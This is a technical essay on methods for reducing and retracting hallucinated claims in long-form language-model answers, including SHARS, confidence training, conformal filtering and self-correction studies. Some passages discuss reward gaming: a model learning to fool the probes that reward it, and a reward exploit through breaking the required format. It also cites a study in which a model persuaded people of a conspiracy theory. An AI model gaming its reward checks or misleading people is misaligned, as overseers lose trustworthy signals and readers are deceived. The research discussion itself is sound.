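1. The model drafts one sentence.
2. It splits the sentence into facts and pairs each with the person or thing it concerns.
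3. It answers questions about each fact several times, and the fact fails if the average semantic entropy of the answers is above a threshold.
4. The system keeps the sentence if every fact passes and discards it if every fact fails. If only some pass, the model rewrites the sentence using those.
5. The next sentence builds only on the text that the system kept. The answer ends when the model finishes, reaches a length limit, or has a set number of sentences in a row discarded.

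The second sentence of the Lindqvist biography contains seven claims. When asked separately for Lindqvist's birth year, the model gives 1912, 1921, 1908 and others, so 1912 fails. The questions about 1930 and her age at publication no longer include 1912, so those answers should vary too. If the other four claims pass, the model can write "She was born in Uppsala, entered the university there at eighteen, and published a flora of Gotland in 1949."

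Two changes make semantic entropy work better on long text. The system pairs each fact with its subject, which prevents vague questions such as "Where was she born?", and tells the model to give every valid answer. Otherwise, if Lindqvist studied both mosses and orchids, a model that named mosses in some samples and orchids in others would appear uncertain. According to Papernotes' summary of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, these changes raised the AUC on a set of biographies from 0.66 to 0.73.

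After discarding a sentence, the system keeps it in the model's context while the model drafts the next one. This encourages the model to move on to another topic instead of replacing 1912 with another guess. The system excludes the discarded sentence from the checking step and the final answer.

### What SHARS gains

Papernotes gives results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on FActScore, a benchmark that asks for biographies. Self-Endorse is an earlier method that checks a model's answers for consistency. The two SHARS rows are settings that favor information and precision. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 4 per unsupported fact:

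| Method | Questions answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% | 0.9 | −25.5 |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% | 3.5 | −11.2 |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% | 7.5 | −5.1 |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% | 8.0 | −1.3 |

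SHARS more than halved the number of unsupported facts and increased the number of supported ones, because the model could use the space for other facts it had learned. If these averages cover only answered questions, the precise setting gives about 9.1 supported facts per question asked, slightly fewer than greedy decoding, and the other setting gives 10.9.

With a penalty of 4, even the precise setting scores slightly worse than writing nothing. At the biography payoffs, putting "probably" before every fact that the precise setting releases would raise the score from −1.3 to about 2.5. Hedging only the more doubtful facts should raise it further.

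The sentence-by-sentence procedure seems to matter more than the detector. When the researchers replaced semantic entropy with plain token entropy, precision was still 70.1%. This fits Obeso and colleagues' finding that the two measures had the same AUC on long answers.

The gain also depends on how often the model is wrong before the check. Suppose a check passes 75% of true claims and 40% of false ones, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.73. If 52 of 100 claims are true, 39 true and 19 false claims pass, and precision rises from 52% to 67%. If 90 are true, as in GPT-4o's biographies, the check removes about 22 true claims and only 6 false ones. This barely improves the score at a penalty of 4 and lowers it substantially at a penalty of 1, unless new sentences replace most of the lost claims.

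SHARS takes about 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take 100 to 500 seconds if the system did all the work in sequence. Running the questions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The longer wait may be acceptable for a medical summary that a doctor will read in an hour, but not for most chats.

### Why the system has to rewrite sentences

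In a separate comparison, SHARS answered 91.8% of questions when it rewrote partly sound sentences and 54.4% when it discarded them. Discarding them raised precision from 69.4% to 73.5% but took 1.6 times as long.

Long sentences explain most of this. If each claim has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others, a sentence with seven claims passes only 21% of the time. A system that stops after three discarded sentences in a row then has a 49% chance of stopping before it releases anything. If the system rewrites sentences instead, it discards one only when all seven claims fail, which almost never happens.

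Small and mid-sized models did better when they rebuilt a sentence from a list of the claims that passed the check than when they had to delete the ones that failed. This is probably because a request to delete a false claim repeats it to the model. With either method, the rewritten sentence could contain a new error, so the system should check it again.

### Exploring first and committing later

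In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to check claims in their private reasoning. In their method, calibration-aware generation, the model reasons as usual but labels each step "reliable" or "unreliable", then writes the answer mainly from the reliable steps. A model could consider 1912 in its reasoning, label that step unreliable, and start the biography with Uppsala.

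To make training examples, the researchers split each step of a model's reasoning into claims and checked them with a search engine. They labeled a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then revised the original answer so that it relied only on reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revisions raised factuality from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the revised answers added nothing new.

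Luo and colleagues justify the cutoff with the same payoff calculation as for asserting and omitting claims. If a true step earns $u_1$ and a false one loses $u_2$, including a step with probability $p$ of being true gains $(u_1+u_2)(p-\tau)$ on average, where $\tau=u_2/(u_1+u_2)$ is the cutoff. We can also use this formula to bound the loss from a poor estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.1, it can lead to the wrong choice only when $p$ is within 0.1 of $\tau$. With $u_1=1$ and $u_2=4$, a wrong choice then loses at most 0.5 points on average.

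The training procedure follows this theory only loosely. Luo and colleagues chose the cutoff by trying several values and compared it with the share of supported claims in a step, not with a probability. A step with nine true claims and one false claim scores 0.9, so it may pass as "reliable" with the false claim still in it.

The next table gives average scores on five sets of questions. The score combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target number. To separate the parts of the method, the researchers also trained models without the reliability labels, and models that used the labels but learned from the original, unfiltered answers:

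| Training | Qwen 3, 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Refusing doubtful questions | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Labels, unfiltered answers | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Filtered answers, no labels | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Labels and filtered answers | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Refusing whole questions did badly because it discarded the true claims along with the false ones. Learning from filtered answers produced about 40% of the full method's gain on Qwen and 60% on Llama, and the labels accounted for the rest. The models use the labels when they write, since their answers became longer when the researchers changed random "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the reverse.

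Unlike SHARS, this method saves time, because the model doesn't answer extra questions. It cut decoding time by 21% to 37% on the three Qwen models, mainly because their answers were 56% to 63% shorter. The scores may not fully reflect what the reader loses, because if the target is 20 supported claims, an answer with 20 gets the same credit for coverage as one with 30.

### Giving each claim a confidence

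The model in *Think Through Uncertainty* gives each claim a confidence score instead of one of two labels, and its answer uses only the claims that score at or above a threshold. In a training example about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago, the model gives 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several, so the answer uses the second claim.

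Choosing a vaguer claim can be better than hedging or omitting a precise one. With a penalty of 4, asserting the exact number would lose 2 points on average. If "several" is worth 0.7 when true, because it gives the reader less information, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 4, or about 0.47. A model unsure of Lindqvist's birth year could similarly write "in the early twentieth century".

In the last stage of training, the model receives a reward for the claims it lists. If $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reward for $N$ claims is

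$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\varepsilon)$$

A claim with probability $p_k$ of being true adds $1-\varepsilon$ with that probability and $-\varepsilon$ otherwise. Its expected contribution is

$$p_k(1-\varepsilon)-(1-p_k)\varepsilon=p_k-\varepsilon$$

Adding the claim therefore has a positive expected value only if $p_k>\varepsilon$. The researchers used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6, so a true claim gains 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, equivalent to gaining 1 and losing 1.5. To match a penalty of 4, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.8, the confidence threshold they applied when the model was in use.

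If $\varepsilon$ is 0, any claim with some chance of being true is worth adding, which encourages the model to pad its answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, there is no gain from adding even a certain claim. In the experiments, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and 1 made the models too cautious.

Under the full reward, an answer that breaks the required format gets −1, while a well-formed answer with four true claims and six false ones gets −2. On obscure subjects, the model can therefore get a higher reward by breaking the format than by guessing. The earlier training stages, which teach the format, may keep this from happening often.

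The researchers first tried to train accuracy and calibration together by adding a term that rewards accurate confidence, but about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. The added term, $1-(z_k-p_k)^2$, with $p_k$ now the stated confidence, favors honesty only weakly. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, stating 0.95 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected reward by only 0.02, while replacing a false claim with a true one, both stated at 0.95, raises the reward by 1.9. Since training compared whole answers with different claims, the differences in accuracy outweighed the differences in calibration.

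They fixed this by training calibration separately, on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences. The final stage then rewarded true claims without changing how the model assigned confidence. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the rival method uses reinforcement learning without confidences:

| Questions | Rival's accuracy | Accuracy with confidences | AUC of the confidences |
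|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.68 |

The paper's headline gain of 39.9% on biographies is relative, equal to about 19 percentage points. Most of it came from the calibration stage, which raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%. That stage trained the model to change how confident it was in its claims rather than the claims themselves, so much of the gain probably came from better filtering.

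The filter still passes too many false claims in biographies and needs recalibrating. If the confidences were calibrated, at least 80% of the claims that passed a threshold of 0.8 would be true. Accuracy was 65.9%, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 percentage points. With a penalty of 4, claims with that accuracy lose about 0.7 points each on average.

### How many redrafts to buy

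When a sentence or paragraph fails, the system can ask for another draft, but each one takes time and computation. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this kind of problem in the 1970s. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply the solution to language models. If each draft has a random value $v$ and a price $c$, the system should keep drawing until it has one worth at least $\tau$, where

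$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,v-\tau)\big]=c$$

At the threshold $\tau$, the expected improvement from one more draft equals the points deducted for writing it. Suppose that, after checking, a draft paragraph about Lindqvist's career is worth 0 points half the time, 2 points 30% of the time and 4 points 20% of the time, and that 0.3 points are deducted for each draft. If the system has a draft worth 2, another draft has a 20% chance of gaining 2 more points, for an expected improvement of 0.4. This is more than 0.3, so the system should write another. Here $\tau$ is 2.5, since 0.2 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.3, and only a draft worth 4 meets it.

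This takes five drafts on average and leaves 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points. The best fixed number of drafts is four, which leaves 1.86 points because the system sometimes keeps drafting after it has already found the best draft. If the deduction per draft rises to 0.6 points, the threshold falls to 1.6, so the system should accept a draft worth 2.

Looking one draft ahead is enough here because the system can always return to its best draft. As that draft improves, another attempt can add less, so this is an example of the monotone case.

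In practice, nobody knows in advance how good the drafts for a particular question will be. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the stopping threshold from the drafts so far and err on the high side, because a system that stops too early generates no further drafts that could show the estimate was too low. On two sets of chat prompts, their method matched the quality achieved with a fixed number of drafts while generating 15% to 35% fewer. A reward model judged overall quality in those tests, so they don't show how well the method improves accuracy.

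A model can also revise its best draft instead of starting again. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three models revise programs up to ten times on 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. Tests of the code gave a reliable score after each round, but there is no comparable way to score a biography.

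Without a reliable score, redrafting can give false claims more chances to pass. Suppose the model doesn't know a fact, so only 10% of its drafts are true, and the check again passes 75% of true claims and 40% of false ones. With one attempt, the system publishes a false claim 36% of the time. With up to three attempts, this rises to 68% if the check's errors are independent. In both cases, only 17% of the claims that pass are true. Limiting redrafts therefore reduces how often the system publishes a false claim, as well as saving computation.

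Semantic entropy is less vulnerable to this than a check that scores each draft separately. It measures how much the model's answers about the birth year vary, and that variation is roughly the same whether the draft says 1912 or 1921. Redrafting is most useful when it moves the model to a topic on which it is more accurate.

### Conformal filtering of a finished answer

Unlike these methods, conformal filtering limits how often a false claim reaches the reader, but it works on finished answers. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests it on systems that search for documents before answering. The filter splits an answer into claims, scores each by how closely it matches the documents, and deletes those below a threshold.

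To set the threshold, a developer needs answers whose claims someone has checked. The developer records the highest score of any unsupported claim in each answer and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 95% and $n$ answers, the threshold is the score at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. With 30 answers, this is the 30th and largest score. By the same ranking argument as for the phrase-density rule, the answer to a similar new question has at most a 1 in 31 chance of containing an unsupported claim that scores above the threshold, ignoring ties.

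A system can meet such a target by saying nothing, because an answer with no claims contains no unsupported ones. On a set of real search questions with the 95% target, only 17% of GPT-6 Luna's answers still contained at least one claim after filtering. Of those, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% of answers before filtering. If the empty answers are counted as successes, the figure rises to 98%.

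Per 100 questions, filtering reduced the number of flawed answers from about 35 to 2, but also reduced the number of fully supported ones from 65 to 15. If a fully supported answer earns 1 point and a flawed one loses 4, the total score rises from −73 to 8. If a flawed answer loses only 1 point, the total falls from 31 to 13. The filter was less severe on trivia questions, where 51% of answers kept at least one claim.

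The scores probably explain part of the loss, because they measure similarity of meaning. A passage about Lindqvist's birth is almost as similar to "She was born in 1912" as to "She was born in 1921". A threshold high enough to exclude false claims with high scores therefore excludes most true claims too. The results come from only 60 questions per set, and each model judged whether its own claims had support.

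The guarantee weakens if the system filters claims while it is still writing, because the later claims no longer resemble those used to set the threshold. Deleting 1912 from a finished biography leaves every other claim as it was, but deleting it from the buffer changes the prefix, so the model may write a different university date or a sentence that none of the calibration answers contained. The later claims may be better, since they no longer depend on 1912, or worse, if the model invents another detail to fill the gap.

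Raising the threshold during writing also no longer reliably removes errors. A higher threshold can only delete claims from a finished answer, but during writing it can change what the model writes next, so an answer with no false claims at a threshold of 0.7 may contain one at 0.8. A single highest score per answer therefore no longer determines which thresholds are safe.

A developer can still test the whole procedure, including redrafts, with a threshold fixed in advance. If the procedure produces no false claims on 59 new questions, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of answers to similar questions will contain one. Trying several thresholds on the same questions and reporting only the best would invalidate this guarantee.

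### Errors that pass every self-check

Any check that compares a model's answers with each other, such as semantic entropy, misses errors that the model makes every time, and redrafts only repeat them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, which are hallucinations where the model guesses arbitrarily and its answer changes from one sample to the next.

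Token probabilities can't expose every false claim. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a test that uses the full distribution of token entropies in an answer instead of only the average. If a model states a falsehood as confidently as a fact, which can happen when the training data were wrong, the two distributions are the same and no test can use them to tell the falsehood from the fact.

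More samples don't help either, and a poorly designed check can make the problem worse. *Reliability Scales Inversely* tests how much such detectors miss by drawing 25 new answers, sorting them by whether they support, contradict or don't address a claim, and using the entropy over these three groups as the doubt score. The score is zero whenever all 25 answers fall into the same group, so a claim they all contradict scores the same as one they all support or one that none of them addresses. A system using this score should therefore also check which group the answers fall into.

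SHARS can't catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false and the model repeats 8 of the false ones every time. Even a perfect self-check would remove only the other 12, raising precision from 80% to 91%. Asking more questions or redrafting more times would not raise it further.

Training with outside fact-checks, as in calibration-aware generation and *Think Through Uncertainty*, can help somewhat. For example, it could lower a model's confidence in all the birth years it recalls for obscure botanists, but it wouldn't show which years were wrong.

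Finding the individual errors requires outside evidence. When Luo and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 relevant documents, its biography score rose from 43 to 88. Calibration-aware generation alone raised the score to 55, and the two methods together raised it to 90. A system with access to search should use it before using 50 times the computation to check its own output.

The system should also check some claims regardless of their doubt score, because searching only when the model seems unsure would miss its consistent errors. It should start with claims that would do the most harm if false, such as drug doses, and those that many later claims depend on, such as a birth year. If the evidence arrives after the system has released the text, it can only make a visible correction.

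## Taking back a claim that is already written

Under the biography payoffs, the system should retract a birth year the reader has already seen if the probability that it is right falls below two-thirds. Models seldom notice and acknowledge their own mistakes without a prompt, so the simplest approach, leaving retraction to the model, is unreliable.

### How often models retract unprompted

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used questions that tempt models into wrong answers. Some set two conditions, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and others ask for the child of a little-known parent of a celebrity. The researchers started a model's reply with an answer it had given before, such as Hillary Clinton, and let it continue. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, for instance by naming another city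 as Clinton's birthplace. The models therefore had the information to reject every wrong answer in the test, but they retracted few of them:

| Model | Two-condition questions | Celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

When they did retract, they were usually right to. Between 77% and 99% of the retractions were of wrong answers.

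To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on the activations that follow right and wrong answers to 2,400 unrelated questions. They call the probe's score the model's "belief" in its answer. On the test questions, the score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. A model's activations just after it writes "Hillary Clinton" often resemble those that follow a right answer, even though the model can say where Clinton was born.

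The researchers then changed the belief directly. They subtracted the average activations after wrong answers from the average after right ones, which gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$, and shifted the activations at the last token of the answer:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}\pm\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lowering the belief made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and raising it made them retract almost none. About half of the answers were right, so a model with artificially low belief also retracts many good answers. The experiment shows what triggers a retraction, but a useful trigger also has to be accurate.

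A model's belief in its answer affects retraction partly by changing whether the model stops after giving it. On the two-condition questions, Llama ended its sentence or its reply immediately after the name 74% of the time. Strengthening its belief in the answer raised this to 99%, and weakening that belief lowered it to 0.2%. When Llama continued, it tended to add details such as a birthplace or profession, which gave it something to check the name against. Adding the word "is" after the name raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted from 26% to 57%. But adding "is" had no effect on the celebrity questions, and Qwen retracted little even though it rarely stopped after the name. A biography always continues after a birth year, usually to the next event in the person's life, so continuing won't by itself lead the model to reconsider the year.

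Training helps more. Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow each answer with a statement of whether it was correct. On the two-condition questions, the trained model retracted 85% of its wrong answers, but the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. Under the biography payoffs, retracting a false claim saves 3 points and retracting a true one loses 1.5. For 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the trained model's retractions gain about 218 points, compared with 73 for the original model's.

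That result depends on half the answers being wrong. The trained model retracted about 24% of its right answers. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong and these rates stayed the same, the trained model would retract 85 wrong answers and 214 right ones, for a net loss of 67 points. The original model, which retracts much less, would gain 39 points.

### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

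Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models handle one error in two places. In one version the error is in the user's message, and in the other it is in the model's own unfinished reply. The errors range from wrong answers to trivial questions to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's text}}$$

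A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the mistake is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 55.6% of the time after a user's mistake and 36.3% after its own has a blind spot of 35%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, with no training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, with its reasoning mode off, went from 12% accuracy to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning on. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several widely used sets of ordinary training examples, the typical answer contains no words like "Wait" or "However". In one large set of reasoning examples, the typical answer contains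 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot shrank on mathematics too, although nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

These gains are impressive, but every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That rate matters a lot in a biography where most claims are true.

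The blind spot also matters much less for errors that models make themselves. Tsui took errors of this kind that the models had left uncorrected and put them in the user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or rereading a whole solution may not have been enough to find the mistake. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did far better in the snowballing experiments, where the researchers asked about one false claim at a time, though those results were probably inflated.

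### Recovery from errors planted in reasoning

Some models do recover well from planted errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model planted a mistake in that opening, and the first model finished the solution. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. The altered opening used 1.5, and Llama 3.3 went on to point out that the problem said 1.2 and used the right rate. These are the shares of problems solved:

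| Model | School problems, normal | School problems, error planted | Competition problems, normal | Competition problems, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 59% | 18% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 91% | 12% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 96% | 43% | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 95% | 42% | 85% | 54% |
| QwQ, 32B | 95% | 66% | 86% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

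DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, was almost unaffected. The smaller reasoning model QwQ recovered well from errors in its own openings, but solved only 24% of the school problems when another model had written the opening. Its checking seems to depend on the text being in its own style.

A model can reach the right final answer without correcting a mistake along the way. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in solutions that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had got right. On school mathematics, the model still reached the right answer 96% of the time, but nearly always by ignoring the altered step. It explicitly corrected the step in only 1.6% of cases. Ignoring an error may be good enough when only the final number matters, but in a biography the false sentence would remain in the text.

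The model was more likely to follow the altered step on harder tasks. It ended with a wrong answer in 22% of cases on a broad knowledge test and 41% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, the figures were 3% and 17%.

The two studies' results on school mathematics are hard to reconcile, since the larger Gemma 2 solved only 12% of the problems in Silver and colleagues' study. Silver and colleagues always planted their errors in the opening. Jia and Mu found that early errors did more damage than late ones, but the gap was far too small to explain the difference between the studies. How each study altered the text probably matters too.

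Either way, planted errors in mathematics are a favorable test because the model can find the mistake by reading the question, which gives the correct overtime rate. But a request for a biography of Lindqvist contains nothing that contradicts 1912.

### Training a model to maintain, retract or correct

Prasad and colleagues use two probes to check each claim while Gemma 3 writes, so they don't rely on the model to notice its own errors. If the hallucination score reaches 0.7, the system opens a separate conversation with the model. The prompt presents the text as a student's work in which a grader has questioned one detail. Attributing the text to someone else may also reduce the blind spot that Tsui measured.

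The model then has to maintain the claim, retract it without a replacement, or correct it, and write a short continuation to match. The system adds any retraction or correction to the original answer, and the model goes on writing from there.

Before training, Gemma was bad at taking back unsupported claims. Given about 1.1 million of them, it maintained 39%, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the mistake without adding another, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right detail.

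The researchers improved these choices with reinforcement learning. Two more probes estimate whether each continuation succeeded, one for corrections and one for retractions. These probes were trained on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded using web search. Gemma itself also checked that each continuation was readable and specific about what was wrong. Using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing. The researchers estimated that grading every continuation with Gemini and web search would have cost at least $344,000.

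A correction earns roughly its estimated probability of success, $q$. A retraction earns 0.65 times its own probability of success, $r$, because retracting is easier to learn and the researchers wanted the model to correct what it could. A further adjustment pushes the model towards six corrections for every four retractions. Without that adjustment, correcting earns more when

$$q>0.65\,r$$

If a retraction has a 90% chance of succeeding, the model should attempt a correction whenever its chance of success is above about 59%.

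### Three choices for Lindqvist's birth year

The biography payoffs set a higher bar. Let $p$ be the probability that 1912 is right and $q$ the probability that the replacement, 1921, is right. Maintaining 1912 is worth $5p-4$ and retracting it $0.5p-1$, as before. If the replacement counts as a new plain claim, correcting is worth

$$0.5p-1+(5q-4)$$

Correcting therefore beats retracting only when $q$ is above 0.8. Here are the three choices when the model has only its memory ($p=0.30$, $q=0.25$), and when a search has found good evidence for 1921 ($p=0.03$, $q=0.95$):

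| Choice | Words added after "born in 1912" | From memory | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | none | −2.50 | −3.85 |
| Retract | "Actually, I'm not sure of her birth year." | −0.85 | −0.99 |
| Correct | "Actually, she was born in 1921." | −3.60 | −0.24 |

When a model has only its memory to go on, replacing one guess with another is worse than keeping the first. The reader gets a second doubtful year and has more reason to trust it, because it looks like the result of a check. A developer who wanted Gemma to follow these payoffs could raise the multiplier for retractions from 0.65 to about 0.9, which would move the threshold for correcting close to 0.8.

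The timing of the correction also matters. If it comes directly after the birth year, the model can still work out the university date and the age from the new year. The model has to correct those too if the correction comes after the sentence, and it can't be relied on to do so. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models often revise their conclusions poorly after losing a statement that supported them. Having the software list the claims that depend on the year and prompt the model about each one is safer.

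### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. They count unsupported claims per answer, with about 60 claims in each:

| Version | Unsupported claims per answer | Points of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing added to its answers | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, corrections added as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
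| The same, after crediting successful corrections | 7.4 | 13 |

The 10 points come from a change in the model itself. It makes about as many claims as before, but slightly more of them are true, even though training rewarded it only for dealing with flagged claims.

The 35 points come from having corrections in the prefix. After a correction such as "actually, let me check that" appears in its answer, the model makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the text. Some of this is caution, since the total number of claims falls from about 63 to 59, but unsupported claims fall by more than six, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the whole drop. With the same probes and its own clumsy corrections, untrained Gemma also made fewer unsupported claims, down from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer, and the overall reduction was 31%.

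The last 13 points are the direct effect of taking claims back. The probes caught about 5.4 of the 9.6 unsupported claims in each answer. Gemma properly corrected 22% of these and properly retracted 36%, which removes 3.1 errors. It also withdrew or changed about 0.9 true claims per answer after false alarms, and the researchers count each of those as a new error:

$$9.6-3.1+0.9=7.4$$

At the biography payoffs, the 3.1 successes save at least 9 points per answer and the false alarms lose about 1.4. Avoiding more than six false claims in the first place is worth about 25 points. A visible correction in this system therefore helps mainly through its effect on the sentences that follow, so a correction near the start of an answer should be worth more than one near the end.

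For their main result, Prasad and colleagues had the model write 32 versions of each continuation, took the most common action, and used the version the probe scored highest. A single version would have been almost as good, with a reduction of about 57%. The answer still has around six interruptions, and 2.3 of the errors the probes caught remain wrong or gain a new mistake.

### False retractions

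Before training, Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none. The reward rules give credit for good corrections and retractions but none for maintaining a true claim, so the model learned to give up flagged claims.

That policy is reasonable at the probes' measured accuracy, because a flagged claim had only about a 15% chance of being true, far below two-thirds. But the option to maintain a claim no longer serves a purpose, and the probe's threshold now determines the outcome.

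This would cause trouble in a more accurate model. The probes flagged roughly 2% of the claims that weren't hallucinations. If only 1% of claims were false and the probes performed as before, about three in four flags would be wrong, and giving up every flagged claim would lower the score. The developer would then have to raise the threshold or reward the model for defending true claims.

Some false retractions do more harm than the original error. In one answer, Gemma correctly named *Eisner v. Macomber*, a US Supreme Court case about taxing stock dividends, but invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner. Its retraction suggested that the case itself did not exist. A reader who believed the retraction would reject an important fact along with the false detail.

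In about 3% of answers, a retraction of this kind disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first made a good correction but later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and immediately taking back what it had said. Limiting the number of retractions per answer would help, and so would forbidding the model to retract the subject of the user's question without outside evidence.

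### Corrections that are themselves false

Gemma can introduce new errors when it corrects itself. In one answer about surgical instruments, it named one real manufacturer and one that apparently never existed, then denied both in its correction. In another, it rightly withdrew an invented trade ruling on Canadian dairy products but falsely added that such disputes mostly avoid formal panels.

Even some successful corrections are closer to retractions. Gemma cited a nonexistent 2010 paper on cancer cells, and its correction replaced the citation with a general statement about "numerous studies". The grader marked this as fixed because the new statement is true, although the reader had asked for details and the correction removed one.

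In training, retracting claims proved much easier than correcting them. After 60 of the 360 training steps, the model properly retracted about half of the hallucinations that the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. The push towards corrections then reduced its combined success rate for retractions and corrections from 53% to 31%. By the end of training, the rate was back at 52%, with 17% corrected and 36% retracted. If the aim is only to stop readers from believing false claims, a system that always retracts could do about as well with much less training. Corrections become valuable when the model has a source for the replacement claim.

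### The risk of training against a probe

A model rewarded by a probe may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more accurate. If the probe read the activations of the model being trained, the model could learn to produce activations that look like those of a good correction, regardless of what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by running each continuation through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applying the reward probes to the copy's activations, which training can't change.

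The model could still produce wording that misleads the frozen copy, so the safeguard needs testing against an outside judge. With Gemini as the judge, using web search, the share of detected hallucinations that the model handled properly rose from 17% to 52% over training when the system used a single version of each continuation. The probes that detect hallucinations found 61% of the trained model's unsupported claims, compared with 62% before training. Neither result suggests that the model had learned to evade these checks.

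However, Gemini also labeled the probes' training data, so the model may have learned to make claims that Gemini wrongly accepts, and this evaluation would miss them. The researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, which makes major errors unlikely. Longer training could also produce evasion that did not appear within 360 steps.

Training with a poor reward can make a model hallucinate more. This happened in an earlier version of the project, when the researchers used Gemma's own written scores as the reward instead of the probes.

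### What readers do with a correction

People often keep relying on a statement after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual experiment. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that the liquids were not the cause. When asked what might have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids. Corrections reduce this reliance, but often not to the level of people who never saw the false statement.

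The evidence is mixed on whether a false claim about a person keeps its influence after a retraction. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that it may do so only when it fits with the other things people have read. That is another reason to correct everything that depends on a wrong birth year. If the biography keeps the old university date and age, those details continue to support 1912.

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which corrections worked better when they repeated the original error beside the right explanation, with little sign that the repetition made people believe the error more. In the paper's own study, 74 students read pairs of news reports while a camera tracked their eyes. Corrections took extra effort to read, but students read the text faster when the correction reminded them of the error.

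A thorough correction can completely undo the effect of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a language model first persuaded people of a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Afterwards, the participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. This correction was much more extensive than a brief "actually", and people may react more strongly when they learn that someone misled them on purpose.

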